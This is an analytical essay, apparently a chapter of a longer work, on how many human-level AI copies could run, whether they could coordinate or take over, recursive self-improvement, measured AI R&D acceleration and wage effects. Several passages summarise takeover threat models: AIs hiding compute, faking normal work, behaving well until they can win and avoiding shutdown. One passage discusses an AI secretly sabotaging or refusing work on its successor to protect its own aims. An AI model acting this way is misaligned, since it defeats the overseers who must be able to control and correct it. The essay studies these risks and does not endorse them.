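Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 produces about 19 trillion tokens a day, using OpenAI's computing capacity and, separately, the number of messages ChatGPT sends. People think at roughly 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, matching GPT-5's daily output would take about 80 million people working eight-hour days.

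That division assumes that GPT-5 needs as many tokens for a task as a person does. But on a set of software tasks, it used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, 3 to 33 times the human figure. This cuts the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and settled on 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

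The comparison with human tokens also shows what goes into Karnofsky's $r$. For a language model, the running compute of one human-equivalent copy is roughly

$$r = 2P \times v \times m$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters (the model's internal numerical settings) used to produce each token, and each parameter accounts for about two operations. The human rate of thought $v$ is a little over 8 tokens per second, and $m$ is the number of tokens the model uses where a person would use one. Epoch AI put $P$ for GPT-5 at 50 to 300 billion. If $m$ were 1, a copy would need about $10^{12}$ to $5 \times 10^{12}$ operations per second, at most a twentieth of what Karnofsky assumed. If $m$ were 30, the upper figure would slightly exceed his.

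Another method ignores tokens and divides the available computing power by that of a human brain. Using $10^{15}$ operations per second for the brain, a common but very uncertain estimate, Epoch AI found that OpenAI could run about 100,000 workers, some 70 times fewer than in its main estimate. Part of the gap arises because this method assumes that each worker works day and night, and assuming eight-hour days instead would give about 350,000. The rest depends on whether an AI that could do everything a person does would need about as much computation as a brain. GPT-5 needed far less, but it couldn't do all that a person does.

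This is also the main weakness of the figure of 7 million. OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees with GPT-5, because most jobs include tasks at which it failed however long it ran. The number of "human equivalents" also varies by task. GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than a person's thoughts would take, so the same computers can do the work of many more translators than programmers. A single number is most meaningful for a system at least as good as people at everything, and in that case it is a minimum.

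The future number of copies also depends on how running costs change. If these costs stay flat, a training run a hundred times larger means a hundred times as many copies. If developers split the extra computation equally between a bigger model and more training data, the model becomes ten times as large and ten times as expensive to run, so the number of copies grows only tenfold. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. They add that companies may spend the savings on larger models instead of more copies.

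### Number against speed

Whoever owns the computers can run many copies slowly or fewer copies fast. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) worked through an example with 1,000 chips of a kind he expected in 2027 and a model of 10 trillion parameters.

To produce a token, a chip has to read the whole model from memory, which is 5 terabytes in this example. A single reading can produce one token for each of many copies, but the chip also has to read each copy's record of what it has seen and written so far. With 440 copies on a chip, those records add 11 terabytes. A chip that reads 720 terabytes per second can read all 16 terabytes 45 times a second. The 1,000 chips therefore run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each, or about five times the human rate of thought as Epoch AI measures it.

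For maximum speed, the owner spreads the model over groups of ten chips, which share the reading, and runs only ten copies on each group. The 1,000 chips then run 1,000 copies in total, each producing 1,350 tokens per second, about 160 times the human rate. Each copy is 30 times as fast as before, but there are 440 times fewer copies, so the total output falls by a factor of about 15.

Extra speed may still be worth paying for, because some work can't be divided. Suppose a project needs 100 years of work, including five years of steps that must be done in order. A million workers at human speed would finish the divisible part within an hour, but the project would still take five years. A thousand workers thinking 100 times as fast would have only a tenth of the million's total capacity, yet they would finish in under three weeks. Extra copies are most useful for searching through many possibilities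 or serving many customers. Speed matters more for long arguments and plans, and for reacting before an opponent does.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that the computers used to train an AI could run millions of copies of it, each absorbing information and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed, except when waiting for the physical world or other software. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks the reader to imagine advising a government about a new nation of 50 million people who can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours.

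Dean's assumptions broadly support the "millions". He expected a training run of about $2 \times 10^{28}$ operations by early 2027. For a 10-trillion-parameter model that uses as many tokens as a person, the formulas above give about 4 million copy-years at human speed. Running that many copies for a year at 10 to 100 times human speed would take 10 to 100 times the computation.

Each citizen of Amodei's country is also far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, so the example can't show by itself that AI merely equal to humans would be dangerous. If the citizens were instead 50 million competent office workers running at ten times normal speed, they would do as much desk work as 500 million people, roughly three times the workforce of the United States. That would still alarm a government if the workers were hostile, but the government would no longer have to worry about weapons or strategies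 that no human could have devised.

### The first copies may be few

These estimates assume that a system needs little computation to run by the time it reaches the human level. The online post *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* questions this assumption. Developers have found that a model performs better when it reasons at length before answering, which takes more computation. They might therefore first match top human experts by letting a model think for an extremely long time about each problem. In that case, $m$ in the formula above would be huge.

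The post includes a rough calculation for a developer that can spend $15 million an hour on computing. A top expert costs $300 an hour, and the AI is supposed to cost ten times as much for the same work, but it works about four times as many hours. The developer can afford

$$\frac{15{,}000{,}000}{300 \times 10} \times 4 = 20{,}000$$

expert equivalents. That would be a remarkable research staff, but it is a long way from hundreds of millions, and it could not outnumber anyone.

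How long the scarcity would last depends on how fast the price falls. The cost of matching an earlier model has sometimes dropped very quickly. After roughly a year and a half of progress, GPT-4o mini was about 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 and perhaps as capable overall. That is a factor of more than 20 per year, though the post describes this as a striking case. At that rate, 20,000 equivalents would become a million in about 16 months. With only a fourfold fall each year, it would take almost three years. The post's author, replying to a commenter, thought the scarcity might last three months or less, but that would require a fiftyfold improvement in a single quarter, which is plausible only if the new systems greatly speed up AI research.

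The commenter had suggested that such a short delay would change little. The author disagreed, because once systems equal to human experts became cheap, the money that had bought a few of them would buy a few systems well beyond human ability. The world might then never have a large population of human-level systems without more capable ones alongside it. If this is right, it is less comforting than it first appears. The early shortage would give people some time to prepare, but by the time human-level systems were numerous, people would also face the more capable ones, which would be worse.

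### From numbers to power

Having many workers doesn't by itself give anyone power over the world. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers whether many AI systems could take that power, setting aside why they would try. He asks the reader to suppose that, for some strange reason, people keep designing AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity.

Several hundred million copies would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Google and more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. They would be only 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, but Karnofsky sees this as a starting point. Each copy could have the skills of a scientist, a software engineer or a financial trader. They could earn money to rent more computers, and they could research how to run more copies on those they had. He thinks their numbers could soon reach billions and their "virtual economy"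 could rival the human one. They could then pay human allies, operate robots remotely, break into other computers and develop weapons. He argues that we should worry if a fast-growing population of skilled humans, comparable in size to ours, were trying to bring down civilisation from another planet using only the internet, and that we should worry about AIs without bodies for the same reason.

*How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, a LessWrong post, reaches a similar conclusion with a smaller population. It considers a colony of brain emulations that could run fast, copy themselves, and test drugs and simulated surgery on the copies. Because they would have identical values, they might be extraordinarily good at coordinating. The post guesses that many fast copies could develop technology capable of killing everyone without first becoming smarter. It adds that running them might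 take much less computation than training a smarter successor, so an escaped system could perhaps get enough.

One commenter objected that this was no longer human-level AI. The commenter argued that a system as capable as all of humanity combined, but with perfect coordination, "is literally a superintelligence", and saw no reason to assume that human-level AI would come in so many copies or run so fast. Computers might even be limited for a few decades to human intelligence running fifty times slower than people, the commenter added.

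I think the commenter is right to call the colony a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues also find it hard to deny that millions of human-level copies, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would amount to one. But the name doesn't make the colony any less dangerous. If each member only equals a person, then one way to build a superintelligence is to build a single AI that equals a person and add enough computers. The objection does show that anyone who says human-level AI could defeat humanity has to defend a claim about computers as well as one about minds.

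The doubt about speed is more substantial, because an early system might well be slow. If it ran at one-fiftieth of human speed, a chain of reasoning that takes a person a week would take it almost a year, however many copies worked on it. This has become less likely with language models, which already write faster than people. But a system that needs very long reasoning to reach human ability could write quickly and still take longer than a person to finish the job.

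Many copies could also be dangerous without rebelling. One risk Amodei lists for his imagined country is that a dictator or a rogue company could control it and use it to seize power. Rulers have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse an order or warn others. Millions of obedient copies could do much of the work of those soldiers and officials. The AIs would need no aims of their own for this to happen, and making them more obedient would increase the danger.

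### Putting the workers to use

A manager suddenly given a million new employees would have trouble finding useful work for them. Someone would have to divide the work, put it in order, check it, and stop the employees from undoing each other's work. Designing one aircraft is much harder to divide among a million people than monitoring a million cameras. If each manager can supervise ten people, a million workers need about 111,000 managers in six layers, and information gets lost at every layer.

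AI managers might do better. Genewein and colleagues note that human organisations need deep hierarchies because people communicate slowly, whereas an AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee. If one AI could supervise 1,000 others, a million workers would need only two layers of management, with about 1,000 managers in all. A developer would also have had years of practice with smaller numbers before running a million. Even so, poor organisation would probably waste much of the work in the early months, and a rival with fewer but better-organised workers might get more done.

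It isn't clear how much a group gains from having many identical members. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of solving a problem. If their attempts are independent, 300 copies have a probability of

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

of solving it between them. If they all think of the same ideas and make the same mistakes, the probability remains 1%, however many there are. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because they receive different instructions and there is some randomness in what they write. Genewein and colleagues point out that human groups benefit from having specialists as well as from dividing up the work, and they regard it as an open question how far copies of one language model can gain in the same way. They observe that groups of AI agents today mostly gain by working in parallel. Amodei expects developers to train some of the copies for particular tasks, which would bring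 back some variety.

The physical world would slow the workers down too. A drug design is of little use until someone has tested the drug on patients, obtained approval and built a production line, and a weapon design needs a factory. Genewein and colleagues expect that even purely digital researchers working at superhuman speed would spend time waiting for experiments, and they doubt that making better chips could speed up without limit. Hundreds of millions of copies might therefore produce far more designs than anyone could build. This makes a sudden material takeover less plausible than it appears in Karnofsky's sketch. Such delays would matter much less for breaking into computers, trading in financial markets and persuading people to help.

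### Rival states and the off switch

Karnofsky says little in his scenario about the world in which the copies appear. Governments already treat advanced chips as strategic goods, and they would probably treat an AI that could do the work of millions of people as a military asset. Several countries and companies would be trying to build one, so the first developer's monopoly might last only a year or two. The developer might use much of its computing power for weapons, surveillance and developing a still better system. Once rivals caught up, there would be several populations of AIs with different owners, and each owner would have a strong interest in watching the others.

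This rivalry makes it harder for a single population to take over, but it adds other dangers. A country that is behind has a reason to skip safety work or to attack the leader's data centres. Fear of attack may also lead governments to put their AI systems in fortified sites with their own power supplies and armed guards. In Karnofsky's account, the AIs' hardest task is to acquire a "headquarters" where nobody can switch them off, and one of these sites might serve as one.

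Karnofsky suggests other ways for the AIs to avoid being switched off. They could recruit people to rent servers for them, or fake the signs of normal work while using a company's computers for their own purposes. They would mostly behave well until they had a real chance of winning, as would-be rebels often do. He adds that a huge population of AIs could run in a relatively small space, perhaps underground.

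His own figures make that last suggestion look doubtful. The Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, can perform about $10^{15}$ operations per second. Epoch AI assumes that companies achieve 5 to 30% of the theoretical speed when running models. Even at 30%, 300 million copies would need about 100 million such chips. That is the computing power Dean expected the world to have by the end of 2027, with data centres drawing about 60 gigawatts. If chips became 20 times more efficient, the copies would still need 3 gigawatts, which is roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors and too much to hide in a basement.

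A smaller group would be much easier to hide. Ten thousand H100s, drawing about 10 megawatts, could run 30,000 copies under the same assumptions. If each copy needed only $10^{12}$ operations per second, as the lowest estimate for GPT-5 suggests, the same chips could run 3 million. The number of copies that could be hidden therefore depends heavily on how much computation each one needs, which is falling. Karnofsky argues that deliberately running few AIs would leave large amounts of unused computing power for any escaped copy that could rent or steal it, so limiting their number would not be enough without better computer security.

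The off switch works well against a population of AIs that people have recognised as hostile and whose servers they can find. It works badly if the AIs have given no sign of hostility, or if hospitals, banks and armies depend on them so heavily that switching them off would itself do great harm.

### Whether the copies would cooperate

Karnofsky replies to those who hope for a balance of power that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. This holds only if the AIs side with each other against people, which he assumes without argument. He does mention that they could coordinate by email, which is surely true, but being able to communicate would not give them a reason to conspire against people.

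*How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* bases its case for cooperation on copies having identical values. But identical values can still lead to conflict. Two people in a shipwreck may both want a place in the lifeboat and fight over the only one left. Whether copies would be rivals or allies depends on what they value. If they all want the same state of the world, such as a disease being cured, they have reason to help one another. If each wants to complete its own assignment, a copy negotiating for a buyer and a copy negotiating for the seller are opponents. AIs from different companies would not even share the same training.

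Amodei doubts that AIs will inevitably seek power. He thinks people who argue that they must are treating vague reasoning as proof, and that real models have a wide range of humanlike motives rather than one goal. He still finds it plausible that some fraction of their strange behaviour will be persistent and destructive. Even rare behaviour becomes a practical concern when there are many copies. If one copy in a million turned hostile, 300 million copies would include 300 hostile ones, though the copies around them might report them.

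To become a threat on Karnofsky's scale, those 300 would have to win over the others. Genewein and colleagues list defence against "persuasion cascades", in which a message spreads from agent to agent, as an open problem for groups of AIs. Copies may be especially vulnerable, since an argument that persuades one will probably persuade many. People trying to stop the copies could exploit the same weakness, because a trick that fools one would probably fool most others.

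## Whether equality leads to superiority

A developer could assign copies of a human-level AI to AI research. If the copies built a better AI system, and that system then did better research, AI might equal people only briefly before far surpassing them. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. If it happened, people would have reason to be reassured by AI's equality with them only during that brief period.

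### Good's argument and Chalmers's

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing to break German codes, published the classic version of this argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave people far behind.

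Good started from a machine that was already far above people, so his argument doesn't show that a machine merely equal to them would lead to anything better. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing step. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI of at least human level before long.
2. If there is such an AI, there will soon be one more intelligent than any human.
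3. If there is an AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon be one far more intelligent.

Chalmers concluded that before too long there will be an AI at least as far above the cleverest human in intelligence as that human is above a mouse. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades, so someone can accept his conclusion and still expect a slow transition. He also qualified each premise with "absent defeaters", where a defeater could be a disaster, a decision to stop, or a lack of interest in going on.

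The second premise matters most for a system that only equals people. Chalmers defended it by arguing that developers will probably build the first human-level AI with a method they can extend. Parents also produce human-level intelligence, but they can't adjust the process to get a more intelligent child. A developer who has trained an AI can train the next one for longer, on more computers and with better programs. People can do this without the AI doing any research. Brain emulation fits the argument less well, because making a copy of a brain more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent than the original.

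Chalmers's third premise depends on gains in intelligence bringing proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every system can design a successor 10% better than itself, the 25th successor is more than ten times as good as the original. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. The computer scientist Toby Walsh made this objection in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017), pointing out that an AI could improve itself infinitely many times without passing a fixed limit.

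The word "self" has also caused confusion, because it suggests a program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a looser arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, in which each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for the next. A company whose AI writes some of its research code may already have a weak version of this loop, though the AI's participation alone doesn't show that the gains will continue.

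### One more researcher

One objection to this argument is that AI companies already employ many human researchers, and no intelligence explosion has followed. An AI equal to one of those researchers would add no more than one extra hire would.

Economists have a simple model that shows how far this objection goes. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, so that when $A$ doubles, a developer can get the same result with half the computation. Let $L$ be the number of researchers. The growth rate of $A$ is then

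$$g = c\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra researchers help. It is usually below 1, because people duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder further progress becomes as $A$ rises. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from an equivalent model, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

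If $\lambda$ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.41, times as fast. Adding a single AI equal to one researcher to a laboratory of 1,000 speeds up progress by only 0.05%, so the objection is right about one copy. Adding 99,000 copies gives the laboratory 100 times as many researchers and makes progress ten times as fast, provided that nothing else slows the work.

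There is a further difference between the copies and human staff. Better algorithms don't create more human researchers, but they may let the same computers run more AI researchers. If $L$ rises in proportion to $A$, the growth rate becomes

$$g \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Progress speeds up if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$ and slows down if $\lambda$ is smaller. With a fixed human staff, progress would slow down for any $\beta$ above zero. The table assumes that $\lambda$ is 0.5 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

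| $\beta$ | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 months | 5.2 years |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1 | 22.6 years | 75 years |

In the top row, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 6.3 years. Nothing real becomes infinite, so some limit outside the model would have to take effect first. Each AI researcher in the table is always only as good as a human one, so the acceleration comes entirely from their growing number. Equality between one AI and one researcher therefore doesn't rule out an explosion. Whether one would happen depends on $\lambda$, $\beta$ and what the model omits.

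### Whether ideas are getting too hard to find

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that an intelligence explosion would require rapid growth to continue for a very long time, and that diminishing returns make this unlikely. One of his main sources is a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity was falling across many industries. They estimated that maintaining the historical pace of improvement in computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also notes that in tasks such as chess, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance.

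Genewein and colleagues accept that AI research probably gets harder too, but reply that researchers could be added much faster. A country needs many years to train 18 times as many scientists, whereas a company could run about 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking computers from other work, or within weeks by installing more. This answers part of Thorstad's objection, since a single twentyfold increase makes up for decades of declining productivity. But an explosion needs repeated increases that keep outpacing the rising difficulty.

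*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that progress can accelerate even if each improvement takes more work than the last. If each doubling of efficiency takes 50% more work than the one before but also doubles the number of workers, the doublings still come faster. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is therefore not enough to refute the argument, which depends on whether effort rises faster than difficulty.

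For AI there is a rough way to do this. When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, the model implies that

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}$$

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort, which includes both staff and computers for experiments, have each tripled every year. This makes the ratio 1, the boundary between speeding up and slowing down. But one estimate they cite is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would make the ratio about 2.1. The past data are too uncertain to show whether the ratio for AI research is above or below 1.

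### Competition for the same computers

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI laboratories are short of computing power for experiments, not researchers. A computer that is running an artificial researcher cannot be used to run an experiment. If the artificial researcher's ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher, the article concludes, "it makes sense to run zero copies".

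The magazine cites a researcher on Google's Gemini models who guessed that the programme would go about five times faster with ten times the computing power. Taken literally, this means progress rises with experimental computing to the power of 0.7. Suppose that it also rises with the number of researchers to the power of 0.3, and that a laboratory moves a tenth of its experimental computers to running AI researchers. The lost experiments multiply the pace by $0.9^{0.7}$, or 0.93. If those computers can run as many AI researchers as the laboratory has human ones, the larger staff multiplies the pace by $2^{0.3}$, or 1.23, and the laboratory ends up 14% faster. But if they can run only a tenth as many, the larger staff multiplies the pace by 1.03, and the laboratory ends up about 4% slower.

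So the magazine's conclusion holds if copies are expensive to run or if extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, but otherwise it fails. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate how well researchers can replace experiments was inconclusive. Even a laboratory with plenty of computers would be limited by the fact that some research steps have to happen in order. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that such limits could delay an explosion even after AI has taken over research entirely.

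Laboratories have chosen to run many copies. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that the company values the copies more than the experiments they displace. It doesn't show that copies are worth running for their ideas, because an agent that writes code saves a researcher's time even if it never has an original idea.

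### Ability at research and ability in general

Walsh distinguishes being good at a task from being good at improving at it. He uses an older example in which a dog that thought faster would still not play chess. Likewise, a machine could match people at law, medicine and conversation without being able to improve its own program.

The definition of equality matters here. The median adult can't do AI research, so an AI that only matched the median adult at every task would add nothing to it, even in a million copies. The model's $L$ counts systems that equal professional researchers. But an AI with uneven abilities could match those researchers at their work before it matched people at other tasks, so an intelligence explosion could begin before anyone agreed that AGI had arrived.

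AI systems can also improve without understanding how they work. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at chess and Go by learning from games against itself, without any knowledge of AI research. Genewein and colleagues expect similar gains from AI systems whose solutions to problems become training data for their successors. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in a board game or a formal proof.

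François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that most of what a clever person can do comes from education, tools and civilisation, and that a human brain raised without them would achieve very little. He wrote that nobody has ever designed an intelligence greater than their own, and that it has taken billions of people over generations to develop what we have. He also regarded science as an existing self-improving system, and thought its progress had been roughly linear even though its workforce and tools have grown exponentially.

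This is a good argument against a lone program that becomes superintelligent just by thinking on a single computer. It is weaker against copies inside an AI company, which can use the company's tools, read its results and build on almost everything that scientists have published. The comparison with science also depends on what one measures, because algorithmic efficiency has grown exponentially for over a decade. Chollet could correctly answer that the people and money behind it grew exponentially too, so the dispute again depends on the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$.

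Progress may also be too narrow to improve every ability. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of model training until the other parts limit further gains. If AI can improve only a part that uses half the computation, even eliminating that part's computation would only halve the total. They also consider AI that rapidly gets better at optimising algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and coding, without getting much better at messier work. Such an AI might be far better than people at programming but roughly equal to them at running a company.

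### Four pathways and seven frictions

An AI could surpass the human level without doing any of the research itself, as Chalmers's second premise implies. Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to superintelligence, which could all operate at once.

Developers might get from human-level AI to superintelligence by continuing to scale up computers, models and data. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient, so the useful computation available grows more than tenfold. It is unclear how much ability each tenfold increase adds. A shift to different algorithms might achieve more, but nobody can forecast such a discovery. Large groups of AIs might be superintelligent collectively, though researchers understand little about how such groups would behave. The last pathway,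 recursive improvement, has no historical precedent. Genewein and colleagues think it could accelerate rapidly, stall or do anything in between.

They also list seven frictions that could slow or stop progress, and give possible ways round each one.

| Friction | How it could hold AI back | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Developers run out of good new data | Simulations, and data that AI systems generate themselves |
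| Resource demand | Investment, chips and energy cannot grow fast enough | Revenue from AI, greater efficiency, new infrastructure |
| Limits of neural networks | Today's approach cannot reach AGI | Further research, with help from weaker AI |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort or bigger experiments | AI researchers that choose better experiments and cost less to run |
| Abstraction barrier | AI trained on human ideas cannot form new concepts of its own | Groups of AIs, and learning by interacting with the world |
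| Evaluation problem | Nobody can test general ability reliably once it exceeds the human level | AI that writes tests and assists human judges |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or a public backlash lead governments to cap progress | Commercial and military competition |

The abstraction barrier is the friction most likely to keep a single AI near the human level. Genewein and colleagues ask what a modern model could do if it were trained only on the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack ideas such as calculus and universal gravitation. If they are right, an AI trained on today's science might master everything people know without going much beyond it. It would keep its advantages in speed, memory and numbers but have to test any new concepts by experiment.

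The evaluation problem also becomes more serious at the human level. Until an AI reaches that level, developers can compare its answers with those of experts. After that, they may not be able to tell whether a new system is better or has only learned to exploit flaws in the test. A self-improving process that relies on faulty tests may improve the wrong thing.

Genewein and colleagues don't settle which frictions will matter, though they guess that the increasing difficulty of research may be only a minor one once companies can run hundreds of thousands of artificial researchers. Their evidence doesn't establish that AI will become superintelligent, but AI would stay at the human level only if progress on all four pathways stalled there.

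### Whether an AI would build its successor

Peter Salib, a law professor, gives a different reason to doubt an explosion. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, he argues that most AIs able to build better AIs would have good reasons not to. People fear a more capable AI because it might pursue different aims and push them aside. An AI equal to people would face the same risk from a more capable successor, which could threaten its survival or its goals if it cared about them.

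The argument is strongest for a system that only equals people. A superintelligence might know how to give a successor exactly the aims it wanted. An AI that understood the problem only as well as human researchers do couldn't be sure of doing this, and if it was cautious it would hesitate, as many researchers do.

But the research might go ahead anyway. The AI might have no lasting aims to protect, or it might want only to do what its developer asks. It might trust a successor trained from a copy of itself more than people trust a machine unlike them, although even small changes in training could alter the successor's aims. Rivalry could also overcome its fears. People who fear superintelligence still work on it because they expect others to build it if they don't, and an AI could reason the same way about its competitors. And if thousands of copies each handle a small task, no single copy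 decides whether to build a successor.

If Salib is right, an AI might remain at the human level because it refused to work on its successor or secretly did the work badly. This is only partly reassuring, because such an AI would be misaligned, protecting its own aims against its developer's wishes.

### Measurements from inside the laboratories

Until recently, almost all of this was theory. AI systems now do enough research work for people to measure their contribution, although most of the data belong to the companies concerned.

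Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the most detailed measure of how far AI development has been automated. Its R&D Automation Index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" refers to AL4, the level at which Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work has reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

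Anthropic compiled the index from internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks. The index measures how much of the work AI does, not how fast the research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic has already met this kind of limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that once Claude was producing most of the code, human review time became the constraint.

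Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself, meaning that progress would go on accelerating with no additional staff or computers. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

$$(\text{return to research}) \times (\text{research gain per point}) \times 6.5 > 1$$

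They put the return to research at 1. A model gains roughly 6.5 points on the index when its useful training computation rises by a factor of about 2.7. Each extra point would therefore have to make research about 15% more productive.

They then compared this threshold with engineers' estimated productivity gains. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have required about a ninefold gain. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues therefore judged that the feedback loops were "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they appeared to be strengthening.

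They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, also questions such surveys in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, citing its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers from them. If the true gain is smaller, the loop is further from the threshold. But an average over 16 points may hide a recent change. For example, if productivity doubled over the last four points, the gain on each was about 19%, which is above the threshold.

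In September Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress, but evidence of a faster pace soon followed. On 5 November, after the company had given it extensive access, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main conclusion, as the blogger thezvi summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. The confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's staff, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

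This is the strongest evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, and it surprised people who had expected much less. thezvi notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. From public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once in the spring of 2026 and otherwise continued at its old rate.

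Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. Researchers at both organisations were also very unsure how to interpret what METR had seen. thezvi reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

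Even a confirmed doubling wouldn't settle whether the acceleration can sustain itself. In the simple model with $\lambda$ at 0.5, progress doubles when research effort quadruples, and this can happen once without leading to another doubling. Anthropic has also kept adding computers, so its record doesn't show what would have happened with a fixed number. To separate the effect of research effort from that of added computers, one would need to know how much a laboratory spends on running AI researchers and how much on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for the former.

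## Economic models of workers who can be copied

If AI research stalled as soon as AI equaled people, and the resulting systems did exactly what their owners asked, nobody would have to fear a superintelligence or a rebellion. But people could still lose their livelihoods to an AI no better than they were, because its owner could make as many copies as there were computers to run them. One more human worker, by contrast, makes little difference to anyone's wage, because that worker is only one person and needs enough pay to live on.

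### What a copy does to a wage

Suppose a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour, and an AI needs 20 units of computing to do what she does in an hour. (All the dollar figures in this example are assumptions.) If a unit costs $4, the AI's work costs $80 and her job is safe. If the price falls to $1, the same work costs $20, and an employer who goes on paying her $30 spends $10 an hour more than a competitor who uses the AI. In general, her wage cannot stay for long above

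$$w_{\max} = p\,a + c$$

where $p$ is the price of a unit of computing, $a$ is the number of units that replace an hour of her work, and $c$ is the cost of setting up and checking the AI. If checking costs $5 an hour, her ceiling is $25.

The ceiling on her wage can fall quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that costs fall fourfold each year, so computing that costs $80 now would cost $20 after one year and $5 after two. Contracts, habit and the trouble of reorganising an office may keep her wage above the ceiling for a while, but new firms without bookkeepers would face none of these obstacles.

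Workers could be hurt less if AI makes most goods cheaper, because $5 would buy more than it does now, though perhaps not more housing or energy. They could also be hurt less if computing stays expensive because so many people want it. If other users would pay $5 for each unit of computing, replacing the bookkeeper would cost at least $100 an hour. Economists have built models to work out which of these effects is strongest in a whole economy.

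### Restrepo's economy

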